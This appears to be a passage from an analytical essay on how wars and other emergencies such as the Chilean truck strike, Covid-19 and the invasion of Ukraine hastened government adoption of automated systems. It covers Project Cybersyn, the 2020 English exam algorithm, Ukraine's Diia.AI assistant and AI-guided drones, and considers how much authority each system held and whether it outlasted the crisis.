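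The rules for ending each measure explain much of the difference in how long they lasted. Opponents of price control only had to stop Congress from renewing it, while opponents of the identity card had to persuade ministers to end it. The card outlasted the war in Europe by almost seven years. A temporary law gives little protection if the people who use its powers also decide when the emergency is over.

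The measures also differed in who gained from them. Withholding gave the Treasury money sooner and spared workers a large annual bill. Its main drawback, extra paperwork for employers, was small by comparison. Price ceilings helped millions of shoppers a little but cost producers a great deal, and meat producers could respond by selling less. The identity card helped the public mainly while food was short. As rationing eased, most of the remaining benefit went to government departments.

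Resistance mattered when it reached people with power. Few people refused to show their identity cards, but one refuser's case reached the Lord Chief Justice, and an opposition party was willing to take up the cause. Tax withholding met little organised opposition, perhaps because Congress had cancelled so much of the 1942 tax.

Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, because withholding had all the advantages at once. Unlike price control, it also had an obvious peacetime use, since a large peacetime government needs a large income tax. Legislators and ministers kept the final say over all three measures, but by the 1950s Congress would have found it hard to stop withholding without another way to collect the same money.

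### Tilly, Higgs and the growth of the state

The sociologist Charles Tilly thought war built the European state. In his account, set out most fully in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), rulers needed men, food and weapons to fight their rivals. To get these from an unwilling population, they set up tax offices, treasuries, supply services and courts. These bodies survived each war and helped the ruler fight the next one. Rulers who raised too little lost their territory to those who raised more. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

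Tilly's account partly supports both sides of the argument about replacement. War strengthened ministries and parliaments in the states that survived, and destroyed them in many of those that did not. The process also took centuries and didn't happen everywhere. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno argued that Latin American governments paid for their wars mainly by borrowing, collecting customs duties and printing money, and that the wars left them with debts instead of strong tax offices.

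In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs studied the shorter cycle of a single crisis. He described a ratchet effect, in which government powers grow during a crisis and then shrink only part of the way back. For example, a government of size 100 might have grown to 110 over ten years of peace. If a war instead takes it to 200 and the return of peace brings it down to 130, the ratchet effect is the difference between 130 and 110. That difference lasts unless the government then grows so slowly that it ends up no larger than it would have been without the war.

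Higgs explained the expansion by how governments pay for a crisis. Frightened citizens want quick action and accept less debate, but their support falls as they notice the cost. Paying soldiers enough to attract volunteers makes the cost visible in taxes, whereas conscripting them at low pay shifts much of it onto the soldiers and keeps that part out of the budget. Price ceilings and compulsory allocation of materials similarly hide costs.

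Part of the expansion then survives because officials and the groups they serve defend it. Higgs accepted this common explanation but thought it incomplete, since courts and voters change too. People who have lived under controls find that elections still take place and many of the warnings were exaggerated. Officials get better at running the controls, and other people build careers around them. The next proposal for government action therefore meets less opposition. He acknowledged that experience could also turn people against controls.

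Some of the three measures fit this theory better than others. Withholding lasted, but Higgs saw it as a way to raise more money, not in itself as an extension of government authority over the economy. Price control did extend that authority. Congress dismantled it, but its quick return in 1950 suggests that politicians had learned to see it as an available tool. British opinion on identity cards moved the other way, from acceptance in wartime to irritation in peacetime.

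### Tests of the ratchet

The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman proposed an earlier version of this idea in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). They argued that war raises the level of tax people will tolerate, and that governments afterwards spend part of the extra revenue on civilian programmes. Econlib's *Government Spending* objects that a ratchet can't explain why American spending stayed stable for so long before 1929, or why it grew steadily after 1953. The first objection is stronger, because the stable period included the Civil War and the First World War. The second shows only that other things also make governments grow, which Higgs accepted.

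Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, tested the theory on US federal spending since 1800. Spending appeared to ratchet up after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After he accounted for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's spending to follow the previous year's, only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression remained clear. Both coincided with a lasting rise in the growth rate of spending early in the 20th century. He concluded that the real puzzle was why government grew so much faster in the 20th century than in the 19th. Holcombe (1997), in *Federal Government Growth Before the New Deal*, dated the start of modern federal growth to before the First World War.

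This is a serious problem for the claim that the Second World War permanently raised federal spending. It is weaker evidence about government authority, which Higgs thought was more important than spending and much harder to measure. The OPA controlled nearly every price in the country, but it planned to spend only about $185 million in one budget year. That was a tiny part of wartime spending, so the agency's creation and closure would barely show up in a study of budgets.

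Later work suggests that the size of the war matters. Karen Rasler and William Thompson, in *War Making and State Making* (1985), examined spending and taxation in Britain, France, the United States and Japan, and found that global wars left lasting increases much more consistently than smaller wars did. Not every crisis expands government to the same degree. The American recessions of the 1890s were nearly as severe as the Great Depression, but federal spending per person grew by only 3.3 per cent a year in that decade, compared with 12.1 per cent in the 1930s. People's existing expectations of government probably explain part of the difference.

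### What citizens got in return

Governments that needed mass armies and mass taxation also needed cooperation, because conscripts can desert or fight badly and taxpayers can hide income. Some scholars argue that these governments therefore had to offer something in exchange, such as votes, welfare or heavier taxes on the rich. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised for the First World War raised their top tax rates much more than countries that stayed out.

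In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), the same two researchers and Massimiliano Onorato used figures on the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 to study what made mass armies possible. They found that armies grew greatly in the 19th century because railways could carry and supply more soldiers, and found little evidence that the French Revolution was the turning point. In the late 20th century, missiles and other accurate long-range weapons made huge armies less useful, and armies shrank. If the bargain depended on mass armies, it belonged to a particular period of military technology. Some writers argue that AI would end states' need for citizens altogether.

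The evidence that war expands voting rights is mixed. In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argued that elites shared power because soldiers wouldn't fight hard in return for promises the elites could later break. Britain fits this reasonably well. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30, and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war. But women in New Zealand had won the vote in 1893 without a war. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Adam Przeworski gave more weight to fear of revolution in explaining why governments let poorer men vote, and to party advantage in explaining why they let women vote. War may have determined when people got the vote in countries where a campaign for it was already strong.

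The wars of the 20th century more often added offices and powers to the states that survived them than abolished existing institutions. The US Congress and the British Parliament met throughout the Second World War, and afterwards elected governments removed some of the new powers and kept others.

The main exceptions came from defeat, occupation and revolution. In July 1940, weeks after Germany defeated France, the French parliament voted to give Marshal Pétain full powers. The Allies took supreme authority in Germany in 1945, and the American occupiers of Japan drafted a new constitution for the country in 1946. In Russia, the strain of the First World War helped bring down the monarchy in 1917, and the Bolsheviks shut the elected Constituent Assembly after a single sitting in January 1918. The new rulers in all four countries still governed through ministries, courts and officials.

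## Crises without war: Chile's 1972 strike and Covid-19

A strike or an epidemic can put a government under some of the same pressures as a war. Time is short, staff are missing and the usual procedures seem dispensable. In October 1972 a truck owners' strike came close to stopping the movement of goods in Chile, and the government used part of an unfinished computer system to respond. In 2020 Covid-19 led governments and firms to adopt software for work that people had previously done face to face.

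### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970, promising to make the country socialist by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the major mining companies and 68 other large firms, and it struggled to manage them all. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation Corfo, asked the British consultant Stafford Beer for help. Beer specialised in cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things, and applied it to running companies.

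Their plan had four parts, the historian Eden Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn*, an extract adapted from her 2011 book. A network of telex machines, which send typed messages over long distances, would connect the state's factories to Corfo. Software on a mainframe computer would look for unusual production figures. An economic simulator would let ministers try out policies, and officials would meet in an operations room lined with screens. The project could use only one mainframe, but the team found 400 stored telex machines that an earlier government had bought and never installed.

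Engineers visited each factory and chose about five figures for it to report daily, such as energy use, raw materials or absences. The software ignored normal values and tried to judge whether an abnormal one was temporary or the start of a trend. In Beer's design, the factory's manager received the warning first, and Corfo was told only if the manager failed to solve the problem within a set time. This puts the software at step one on the scale of authority, because it could report that a textile mill was short of cotton, but people had to find more.

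The manager's head start seems to have disappeared in practice. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programming team, told Medina (*Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, 2014) that his office sent results straight to Corfo without notifying the managers. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notes on Medina's book, quotes a slightly different account, in which the staff alerted the factory, Corfo's telex room and the project director at once. Either way, Corfo gained a closer view of the factories than the design intended, without anyone changing a law.

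### The strike of October 1972

The truck owners went on strike against a plan for a state trucking body, and shopkeepers, bank staff and professional associations joined them. The government extended the telex network beyond the factories, and Flores set up an emergency centre at Corfo with about 20 machines. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used them to learn which roads were open, where fuel was running short and which trucks they could still send. A Corfo official told Medina that this let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking truckers. Americas Quarterly also reports 200 loyal trucks, but puts the number of striking trucks at 50,000.

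The operations room didn't exist yet, and Shalizi finds no sign that anyone used the software that flagged unusual figures. He thinks telegrams would have worked just as well. Medina gives the network more credit and says it helped the government survive. Both report that Allende brought senior officers into his cabinet, and Shalizi stresses that this political compromise ended the strike. *Chile*, a collection of articles on the Allende years, suggests that industry held up better than agriculture partly because workers tried to keep factories going against their managers' wishes.

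Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure the telex's effect. He estimated how much the loss of trucking should have reduced output in each of 20 industrial sectors, then compared this with actual output. The strike cut total industrial output by roughly 9 per cent. Four sectors that the government had given priority did better than predicted, by an average of 17 points on an output index. Four sectors picked at random would show a gap that large about one time in ten, so the result may be due to chance. The advantage was concentrated in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and help from the army with distribution. Food and drink, which needed coordination most, gained no measurable protection. The army's help may therefore explain part of the telex's apparent effect.

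The crisis sped up adoption afterwards. Corfo set up a department to connect more factories, and the president's office began to receive a daily report on production and transport, with figures that were a few days old instead of taking six months to collect. By May 1973 the system covered, to some degree, 26.7 per cent of the nationalised firms, and these earned half the sector's revenue. When the truckers struck again that August, the telex again helped officials find trucks and open roads. It could not stop opponents from attacking the vehicles, and 20 people had died by mid-August.

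The other parts never came into regular use. The software ran, but Shalizi concludes that its results arrived too late to warn anybody. The simulator remained an experiment. The team finished a prototype of the operations room at the end of December 1972, with slides of charts that designers had drawn by hand. Photographs of the room later made the project famous, which may be why Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls it a masterful branding effort.

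Adoption also depended heavily on individuals. Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, dropped the system when the manager who supported it left. Some managers had joined for the free telex machine. According to Medina, one engineer wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager really motivated by the idea of a revolution in management. He wrote that people accepted the tools because they made the old kind of management more effective. Flores, by then a minister, had come to doubt that any such system could deal with inflation, the black market or a possible coup.

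On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Medina doesn't know why, but Shalizi infers from her book that he wanted to be closer to the telex centre. The armed forces overthrew him three days later, and he died in the palace that day. Officers tried to understand the system, failed, and took the room apart. The emergency destroyed an elected government, and the military rulers who replaced it closed Congress and governed until 1990.

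### Working from home

Covid-19 changed habits in many more countries, and one of the best measured of these changes is working from home in the United States. Before the pandemic, Americans worked fewer than 5 per cent of paid days at home according to HCAMag's *New study shows work from home is settling down*, or about 7 per cent according to the 2019 national time-use survey. The share reached roughly 60 per cent in May 2020. It was about 26 per cent in July 2026, according to *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Barrero, Bloom and colleagues have surveyed American workers every month since the first lockdowns, but their early surveys counted people instead of days, so the peak is only roughly comparable with later figures.

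The share of days worked at home fell quickly until 2022 in every education group and slowly after that. People with a graduate degree worked 59 per cent of their days at home in 2020 and 32.7 per cent in 2026. For people who had not gone beyond high school, the share fell from 31.4 to 19.1 per cent. Since the middle of 2022, employers' plans have matched what people actually do, although employees would like about half a day more at home each week.

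Barrero and colleagues also estimate what would have happened without the pandemic, which is rare in this subject. They calculate that the lasting rise equals almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace, so the United States might otherwise have reached today's level in the late 2050s. This probably overstates the pandemic's effect, since better video calls and faster connections would have sped up the earlier trend, but a large part of the change clearly came from the emergency.

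In *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (2021), Barrero, Bloom and Steven Davis had explained why they expected working from home to last. People found it worked better than they had expected, the stigma faded, and the average worker had already spent 15 hours and $561 setting up at home. But working from home did not alter anyone's authority. Employees had the same managers as before, with the same power to hire, fire and promote.

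### The contact-tracing app

The National Health Service released its app for England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Phones carrying it exchanged random codes by Bluetooth. When someone tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app on other phones checked whether it had recorded that person's codes, scored the risk from the distance and length of the contact, and displayed an instruction to isolate if the score was high enough. A human contact tracer could impose a legal duty to stay at home, but the app's instruction was only advice, partly because the government didn't know who had received an alert. The app was therefore at step two on the scale.

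Chris Wymant and colleagues, in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (2021), studied the app's first three months, when about 16.5 million people, 28 per cent of the population, used it regularly and it sent some 1.7 million alerts. They estimated the number of cases it averted in two ways. The first used the number of alerts, the 6 per cent of alerted people who later tested positive, and assumptions about how many infections their isolation prevented. It gave 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000). The second compared neighbouring districts that were similar except in how many people used the app, and gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). The higher figure may include the effect of some other difference between the districts, since people who install such an app may also be more careful in general. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*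 (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the app averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

The app seems to have worked, but it did not last. In one week of July 2021 it sent nearly 690,000 alerts, and employers complained that it was leaving shops and factories short of staff. Some people deleted it. The government made it less sensitive in August, and later that month stopped requiring fully vaccinated contacts to isolate. England ended the legal duty to isolate in February 2022 and free testing for most people that April. With fewer tests, the app had fewer infections to report, and the health service closed it on 27 April 2023.

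### The exam formula of 2020

In March 2020 the government closed schools and cancelled the summer's exams, including A levels, which decide most university places in England. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) explains that teachers had prepared these students and followed their progress. But schools had no chance to agree on a common standard, and some would be more generous than others, as *How Ofqual Standardises Grades* points out. Ministers also wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years. Exam boards therefore put the grades through a statistical model.

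For a large A-level class, the model started with the grades the school's students had earned in that subject from 2017 to 2019, then adjusted for how the new students' exam results at 16 compared with their predecessors'. Suppose 20 per cent of a college's biology students used to get an A or A*, the top two grades. Based on results at 16, the model predicts that share to be 26 per cent for this year's students and 22 per cent for the previous ones. It adds the four-point difference to 20, so 24 per cent of this year's students get an A or A*. In a group of 50, those are the 12 students whom the teachers ranked highest. If the teachers had proposed an A or A* for 17 students, the other five get a B, regardless of the quality of their work.

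In these large classes, only the teachers' ranking of students counted. Classes of about five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, because past results are a poor guide for so few students, and classes of up to about 15 got a mixture of the teachers' grades and the model's. Fee-paying schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points on the previous year, compared with 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) defended the model by comparing its results with the teachers' proposed grades instead. By that measure, the adjustments were similar across social groups, with larger cuts for better-off students at A and A* and for poorer students at lower grades. Both comparisons are correct, but students who felt cheated mostly noticed the one between types of school.

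Few people could check the model in advance. FE Week's *Ofqual predicts slightly better GCSE and A level results* reported that Ofqual would withhold the full details until results day because it feared some students would work out their grades early, or get them wrong and worry. Scotland, which had used a similar method, published its results on 4 August and withdrew them a week later after protests, but England still went ahead with its model.

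On Thursday 13 August the exam boards issued the A-level results. The formula had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades, most by one grade and about 3.5 per cent by two or more. Students lost university places that morning. They could not appeal on the ground that they deserved a higher grade. They had been promised that they could use their mock exam results, but on Saturday Ofqual published the rules for this and withdrew them within hours. Students protested against the algorithm outside the education ministry in London, lawyers prepared a court case, and MPs from the governing party began to object.

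The government gave way on Monday 17 August. Each student would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records the same rule for GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from 27.6 per cent under the formula to about 38 per cent. It had been 25 per cent in 2019. Around 15,000 students whose first-choice university had rejected them now met its conditions, and universities had to find room for them. The head of Ofqual resigned and the ministry's most senior civil servant lost his post.

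Of all the systems in this section, the grading formula comes closest to replacement. Examiners normally read students' work, but in 2020 a calculation settled the grades without any examiner reading it or anyone approving individual cases, which is step four on the scale. Teachers contributed rankings, but for most students the past results of others at their school mattered more than their own teacher's opinion of their work. The formula gained this role within five months during the emergency and lost it after four days because of public anger.

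Protest could work because ministers still had the final say. They could also replace the formula's grades with the teachers' grades, which Ofqual had already collected. If Ofqual had collected only rankings, withdrawing the formula would have left several hundred thousand young people without results in the week when universities allocate places, and ministers might have kept it. When Covid-19 disrupted exams again in 2021, the education secretary said he would trust teachers rather than algorithms. Exams returned in 2022.

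The public did not reject statistics in grading altogether. For about ten years before the pandemic, exam boards had used students' earlier results to help decide how many marks each grade required, so that standards stayed similar from year to year, and they still do. Few students knew about this, and few objected. The practice slightly affects everyone who sits the paper, but each student's rank still depends on the marks an examiner gives. The 2020 model instead set the grades of individual students who had no exam paper to point to as evidence.

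### Why the habit outlasted the two systems

| Measure | At the start | At its height | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working from home, United States | 5 to 7 per cent of paid days before the pandemic | About 60 per cent, May 2020 | About 26 per cent |
| Contact-tracing app, England and Wales | Released September 2020, 16.5 million regular users in its first months | Nearly 690,000 alerts in a week, July 2021 | Closed since April 2023 |
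| Exam formula, England | Developed from March 2020 | 39 per cent of teachers' A-level grades lowered, 13 August 2020 | Withdrawn since 17 August 2020 |

No single authority could end working from home, because millions of employees and employers decided separately whether to continue. Many of them had something to gain, such as less travel or a smaller office. By contrast, one government department could close the app, and one minister could withdraw the formula. Working from home also lasted partly because it remained useful after the emergency, as American tax withholding did after the war in which it was introduced. The app was of no use without tests and isolation rules, and the formula was no longer needed once students could sit exams.

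Opposition also depended on how the harm was distributed. An unwanted alert kept someone at home for ten days and did nobody visible harm, so opposition to the app built up slowly, and people mostly ignored or deleted it. The formula harmed a large number of identifiable people on a single morning. Their results showed only the calculated grade, but they could ask their school or college what grade the teachers had proposed and compare the two. If an AI system turned people down for a benefit one at a time over several years, and they never saw an alternative decision, they would find it harder to organise.

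None of these systems had the abilities of AI in 2026. Cybersyn's software ran on a machine far weaker than a modern phone and compared a few numbers with their usual range. The app scored distance and time, and the exam model could only redistribute grades. An AI system today could read a student's coursework, give reasons for a grade and answer the appeal. It might make fewer obvious mistakes and so provoke less anger, even when its reasons were wrong and hard to check. Its users might also keep it after the emergency because it was useful for many other tasks, as Chile's officials kept the telex.

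The emergencies also differed from war. During the pandemic, a government could return to a slower method without giving an enemy an advantage, and England lost nothing to a rival by trusting its teachers. A general staff that withdrew a targeting system four days after a scandal might have to do so while the enemy was still using one.

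## Ukraine since 2022: AI in a state at war

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the war was still going on in November 2026, when Ukraine's chief AI officer told Euronews (2026) that the need to keep essential public services running had sped up the country's adoption of AI. The officer is well placed to judge this, but has the job of promoting AI in government. The war has had very different effects on the AI systems that answer citizens' questions and issue certificates and on those that help soldiers find and hit targets.

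### Diia and Trembita before the invasion

Volodymyr Zelensky became president in 2019 after promising a "state in a smartphone". His government set up a Ministry of Digital Transformation under Mykhailo Fedorov, who released an app called Diia in February 2020. At first it showed little more than a driving licence. In August 2021 digital passports gained the same legal standing as paper ones, which Koval describes as a world first. Well over 10 million people were using the app by the start of 2022.

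Diia depends on a less visible system called Trembita, through which government databases exchange information. Its designers modelled it on Estonia's X-Road, which has done the same job since 2001. If a housing office needs to know whether an applicant already owns a flat, its computer sends an encrypted query to the property register's computer, which checks that the office has the right to ask and returns only the relevant entry. Without Trembita, the applicant would have to fetch a paper extract from the register. Each agency keeps control of its own register.

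The government had also paid people through Diia before the invasion. In December 2021 it began offering 1,000 hryvnias, about $37, to adults vaccinated against Covid-19, and millions applied in the app. It had adopted a plan for AI in 2020, according to the OECD.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed a war in eastern Ukraine from then on. This earlier conflict may explain part of Ukraine's progress before 2022.

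### What the invasion added

In March 2022 the government reused the Covid payment scheme to send 6,500 hryvnias, about $220, to people who had lost their work in regions under attack. People who had fled their homes could soon register in the Diia app and claim a monthly allowance of 2,000 hryvnias for an adult and 3,000 for a child or a disabled person. That spring, owners of bombed homes also became able to report the damage through the app. Compensation for repairs began in May 2023, and a local commission checks each claim before the state pays.

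The war also changed where the state keeps its data. Ukrainian law had required officials to store important records on servers inside the country, but parliament relaxed the rule a week before the invasion. Officials then copied registers to foreign data centres, partly on suitcase-sized storage devices that Amazon sent through Poland. By the end of 2022 Amazon said it had moved 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes.

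In *Создаем технологическое будущее во время войны* ("Creating a technological future in wartime"), a column on her first 100 days as digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk describes this protection in 2026. Key data centres are underground and backups are abroad. In a power cut, batteries can keep 92 per cent of mobile masts running for up to eight hours, and generators can keep 70 per cent running for more than three days. Countries at peace can spend much less of their engineers' time on such work.

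Her ministry keeps adding services that only a country at war would need. People who have left occupied territory can now resign remotely from their old jobs, and Diia accepts more types of claims for the international register of war damage in The Hague. Koval says the app has more than 24 million users and the web portal more than 7 million.

The emergency online services of 2022 were forms connected to registers, and commissions or officials decided the difficult claims. None of these services needed AI. The invasion therefore sped up digital government well before Ukraine had an AI assistant for its citizens.

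### How Diia.AI issues a certificate

The ministry launched its AI assistant, Diia.AI, on the Diia web portal on 1 September 2025. The Ukrainian company Kitsoft built it with Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to the Atlantic Council. The first document it could issue was an income certificate.

A bank, for example, might ask a customer to prove what she earned last year. She logs in to the portal, which confirms who she is, and types "Get an income certificate". The language model identifies the service she wants. Diia then looks up her income in the state's records, fills in the certificate and sends it to her email address and portal account. This takes about two minutes, according to *ДіяAI меняет формат общения с государством*, a report on the assistant by the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua.

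*Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2025) states that sensitive data stay within Diia's own secure systems and do not enter the Gemini model. If so, Gemini probably does little more than interpret the request and conduct the conversation, while older software fetches the data and produces the document.

In May 2026 the ministry added the assistant to the mobile app, with three services that users can complete in the chat. The first two provide certificates of residence, one for adults and the other for their children. Veronika Dovhaniuk explains in *"Diia" launched its own AI agent in the application* that a parent selects one child or all of them, then downloads the document from the chat. The third service is for traffic fines. The assistant sends the driver the date, amount and details of the violation, then a payment link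 and, after payment, a receipt.

By autumn 2026 Ferchuk could add an instant credit-history check, meant to protect people from loans that fraudsters take out in their name. This brings the number of services that Diia.AI can complete to five. It explains more than 200 others, such as how to register a business or apply to marry, and directs people to the right form. The state offers about 250 services online, according to Antena 3's *Kievul propune Uniunii Europene să folosească Ucraina drept teren de testare*, a Romanian report on an interview with Ferchuk. Diia.AI therefore completes roughly one in 50 of them.

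Diia.AI issues certificates without an official's approval, which puts it at step four on the scale of authority. But there is nothing to decide, because a certificate only repeats what is in a register. There is also nothing to decide when the assistant shows a user a fine, because the police have already imposed it. When it suggests a benefit that someone might claim, it is at step two, and the agency responsible still decides whether to pay. Users could already get a residence certificate through Diia's menus, so for that service the AI has replaced a menu search.

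A related system, the AI consultant for Diia's support service, has taken over more human work. Human operators used to handle the service's inquiries but could not answer them all in real time. The consultant now resolves more than 90 per cent of inquiries and responds in about five seconds, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026). The operators had no legal power over the people they helped, so the software has not gained any by taking over their work.

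The number of people who have tried Diia.AI has grown very quickly, going by the government's own figures.

| Date | Users so far | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | More than 200,000 | The ministry |
| May 2026 | More than 350,000 | Oleksandr Borniakov, then acting minister |
| A week after release | More than 1 million | Koval |
| Autumn 2026 | More than 10 million | Ferchuk |

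Holovne v Ukraini's *В Україні запускають Дія.AI* (2026) reported Borniakov's figure and about 2 million messages in total, or fewer than six per person. Koval does not say in which week the number of users passed a million, but it must have been after the release in the app, since the portal version had drawn only 200,000 people in five months. Putting the assistant on phones did more to increase its use than events at the front that spring.

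These figures count people who used the assistant, some of whom may have typed only one question. They don't measure how many documents it issued or how many mistakes it made. The ministry released the app version as an open beta, a public test of unfinished software, and said the assistant was "still learning". Ferchuk writes that it helped 3.7 million people in three months but does not say whether the test has ended. Ukrainians used Diia's services more than 32 million times over her 100 days, so most of this use probably still goes through the ordinary menus.

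### Dependence on Google

*Diia.AI on mobile* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026) calls Gemini the "technological core" of the Diia.AI assistant. The assistant runs on Google's cloud platform, and British and Swiss aid programmes supported its development. Google could raise its prices or withdraw the model, and a foreign government could press it to do so.

For now, Ukraine could cope with losing Gemini. The menus would still work, and Ferchuk stresses that nobody is abolishing paper documents, so people can always go to a service centre in person. Officials can therefore switch the assistant off in practice as well as in law. This would be harder if a future government closed the service centres because nearly everyone was using the chat.

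The government wants its own Ukrainian language model, running on computers inside the country. The OECD gave the target date as December 2025. In February 2026 the ministry promised to present the model that year, and it has since drafted a rule to collect books, documents and archive material for training such models, according to UA.News' *Ukraine plans to create a national database for training artificial intelligence*. Despite Koval's claim that bureaucracy has vanished, the government apparently still has to pass a Cabinet resolution before it can assemble the texts.

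### The "agentic state" and the OECD's findings

The ministry calls its larger plan the "agentic state". Fedorov defined this in October 2025 as a state that provides services to citizens "even before they request them". When a child is born, for instance, software lists the payments and other benefits the parents could receive. Valeriya Ionan, a former deputy minister, argued that AI agents can manage complexity and decision-making "at a scale no workforce can match", the Atlantic Council reported.

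The OECD's review of Ukraine, which covers the period up to June 2025, found mostly small AI projects. The ministry's AI centre had run 16 pilots, half of which were on the way to becoming basic working products. A chatbot called Natalka, which advises organisations on connecting to Diia, had handled 2,300 requests in five months and cut specialists' workload by 30 per cent. An employment system had matched the skills of more than 12,000 job seekers to vacancies and courses. The foreign ministry's AI spokesperson, Victoria, is a computer-generated woman who reads consular news written by people.

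These projects mostly inform or recommend, and so do newer ones. In June 2026 the government allowed AI to assist clerks at Diia's walk-in public service centres, according to Daily News' *ШІ допомагатиме адміністраторам ЦНАПів надавати послуги та підвищувати рівень знань* (2026). The ministry also plans to help court employees process cases faster. Some courts had already tested software that sorts incoming cases, though judges still decide them.

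Official figures on the scale of these projects can be hard to reconcile. The OECD reported that Mriia, an education app with AI features, was expanding to more than 2,000 schools and other institutions. Ferchuk, writing more than a year later, counts 737 schools, and Koval describes the part that writes tests for teachers as a pilot in 150 schools. All three figures may be correct if the first covers planned schools, the second connected schools, and the third schools using a particular tool. But relying on the first figure alone would greatly overstate how far AI has spread.

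The OECD identified many gaps in Ukraine's oversight of government AI. In mid-2025 the country had no independent body to supervise government AI and no central register of the systems in use. An expert committee gave strategic advice but had no authority to monitor. Agencies had no standard way to measure error rates or savings, and the AI rules for civil servants were voluntary. Government bodies had launched some pilots, such as chatbots and avatars, before publishing any assessment of their effects.

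The war also affected the order of the OECD's advice. The OECD thought the government could train staff, write guidelines and start measuring results during the war, but it put an independent regulator, a permanent coordinating body and better rules for buying AI among the priorities for reconstruction. If Ukraine follows this order, it will expand its use of AI for years before it has strong supervision, which is close to what Kempkey and colleagues fear in states weakened by long wars.

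The war is only part of the reason for the delay. In 2023 the government chose to start with voluntary codes and move to binding law from 2026, so that companies and agencies could prepare. Ukraine also hopes to join the European Union, whose AI Act regulates many government uses as high-risk. The government expected to pass a law creating a digital regulator by the end of 2026, which suggests that it is not simply abandoning the country's institutions.

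### Delta, Brave1 and guided drones

The armed forces have moved further and faster. Delta, their main battlefield information system, combines drone video and other reports on a shared map, so that a drone crew, an artillery battery and a headquarters can all see the same enemy vehicle. Volunteers and soldiers began developing it years before 2022, during the war in the east. On its own, Delta is at step one on the scale of authority, because it shows commanders what is happening and leaves the decisions to them.

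Brave1, a government programme started in April 2023, connects the armed forces with companies that make new weapons. It gave 116 grants worth more than 963 million hryvnias, roughly $20 million, in the 100 days that Ferchuk's column covers. Since 2025 it has also run an online market where units can choose their own drones and other equipment, using points they earn for hits proven with video. The scheme moves some buying decisions from offices in Kyiv to front-line units, so people still make those decisions.

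The war has produced a lot of data for training AI. One government platform holds more than 5 million images in which people have marked the objects, and companies using another have made over 1,000 models for intercepting aircraft and drones, according to UA.News' *Ukraina integruje platformy sztucznej inteligencji służące do rozpoznawania celów powietrznych*. The defence ministry is joining the two platforms, mainly to get better at recognising the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Britain and Denmark can train their own models on the Ukrainian data but cannot download it.

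AI also guides some drones in the last stage of their flight. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by watching video from its camera, but jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone gets close. With AI guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works. Software in the drone then tracks the target in the video and steers towards it, even if the link is lost.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. On average, a unit needs almost seven drones for one hit at 15 per cent and fewer than two at 75 per cent. This is an outside researcher's estimate, not the result of a controlled trial, and crews may save the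 better drones for easier targets. But even half the improvement would matter greatly to an army short of soldiers.

*Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, doubts that AI has been the main cause of Ukraine's successes. It gives more credit to joining separate systems and their data together, and to an authority strong enough to make this happen. A drone that can find a tank is of limited use if the nearest artillery battery does not learn where the tank is. The American armed forces had a similar problem with radar in the 1940s.

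Ukraine still keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions, and pilots still fly most of its drones, according to Military Times' *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). An AI-guided attack drone is at step three because the software acts only after the pilot has chosen the target. The pilot cannot call the drone back once the link is gone, just as a gunner cannot recall a shell.

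Danylo Tsvok, who leads the defence ministry's AI centre, wants a single network that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. He told AP (2026) that the aim was battlefield efficiency, not complete autonomy, and that full integration could take three to five years. But he expects AI systems to become faster than the people who approve their proposals, and human approval would then slow the army down. As defence minister, Fedorov spoke openly of deploying fully autonomous front-line defences, according to the Atlantic Council. Such defences would be at step four or beyond.

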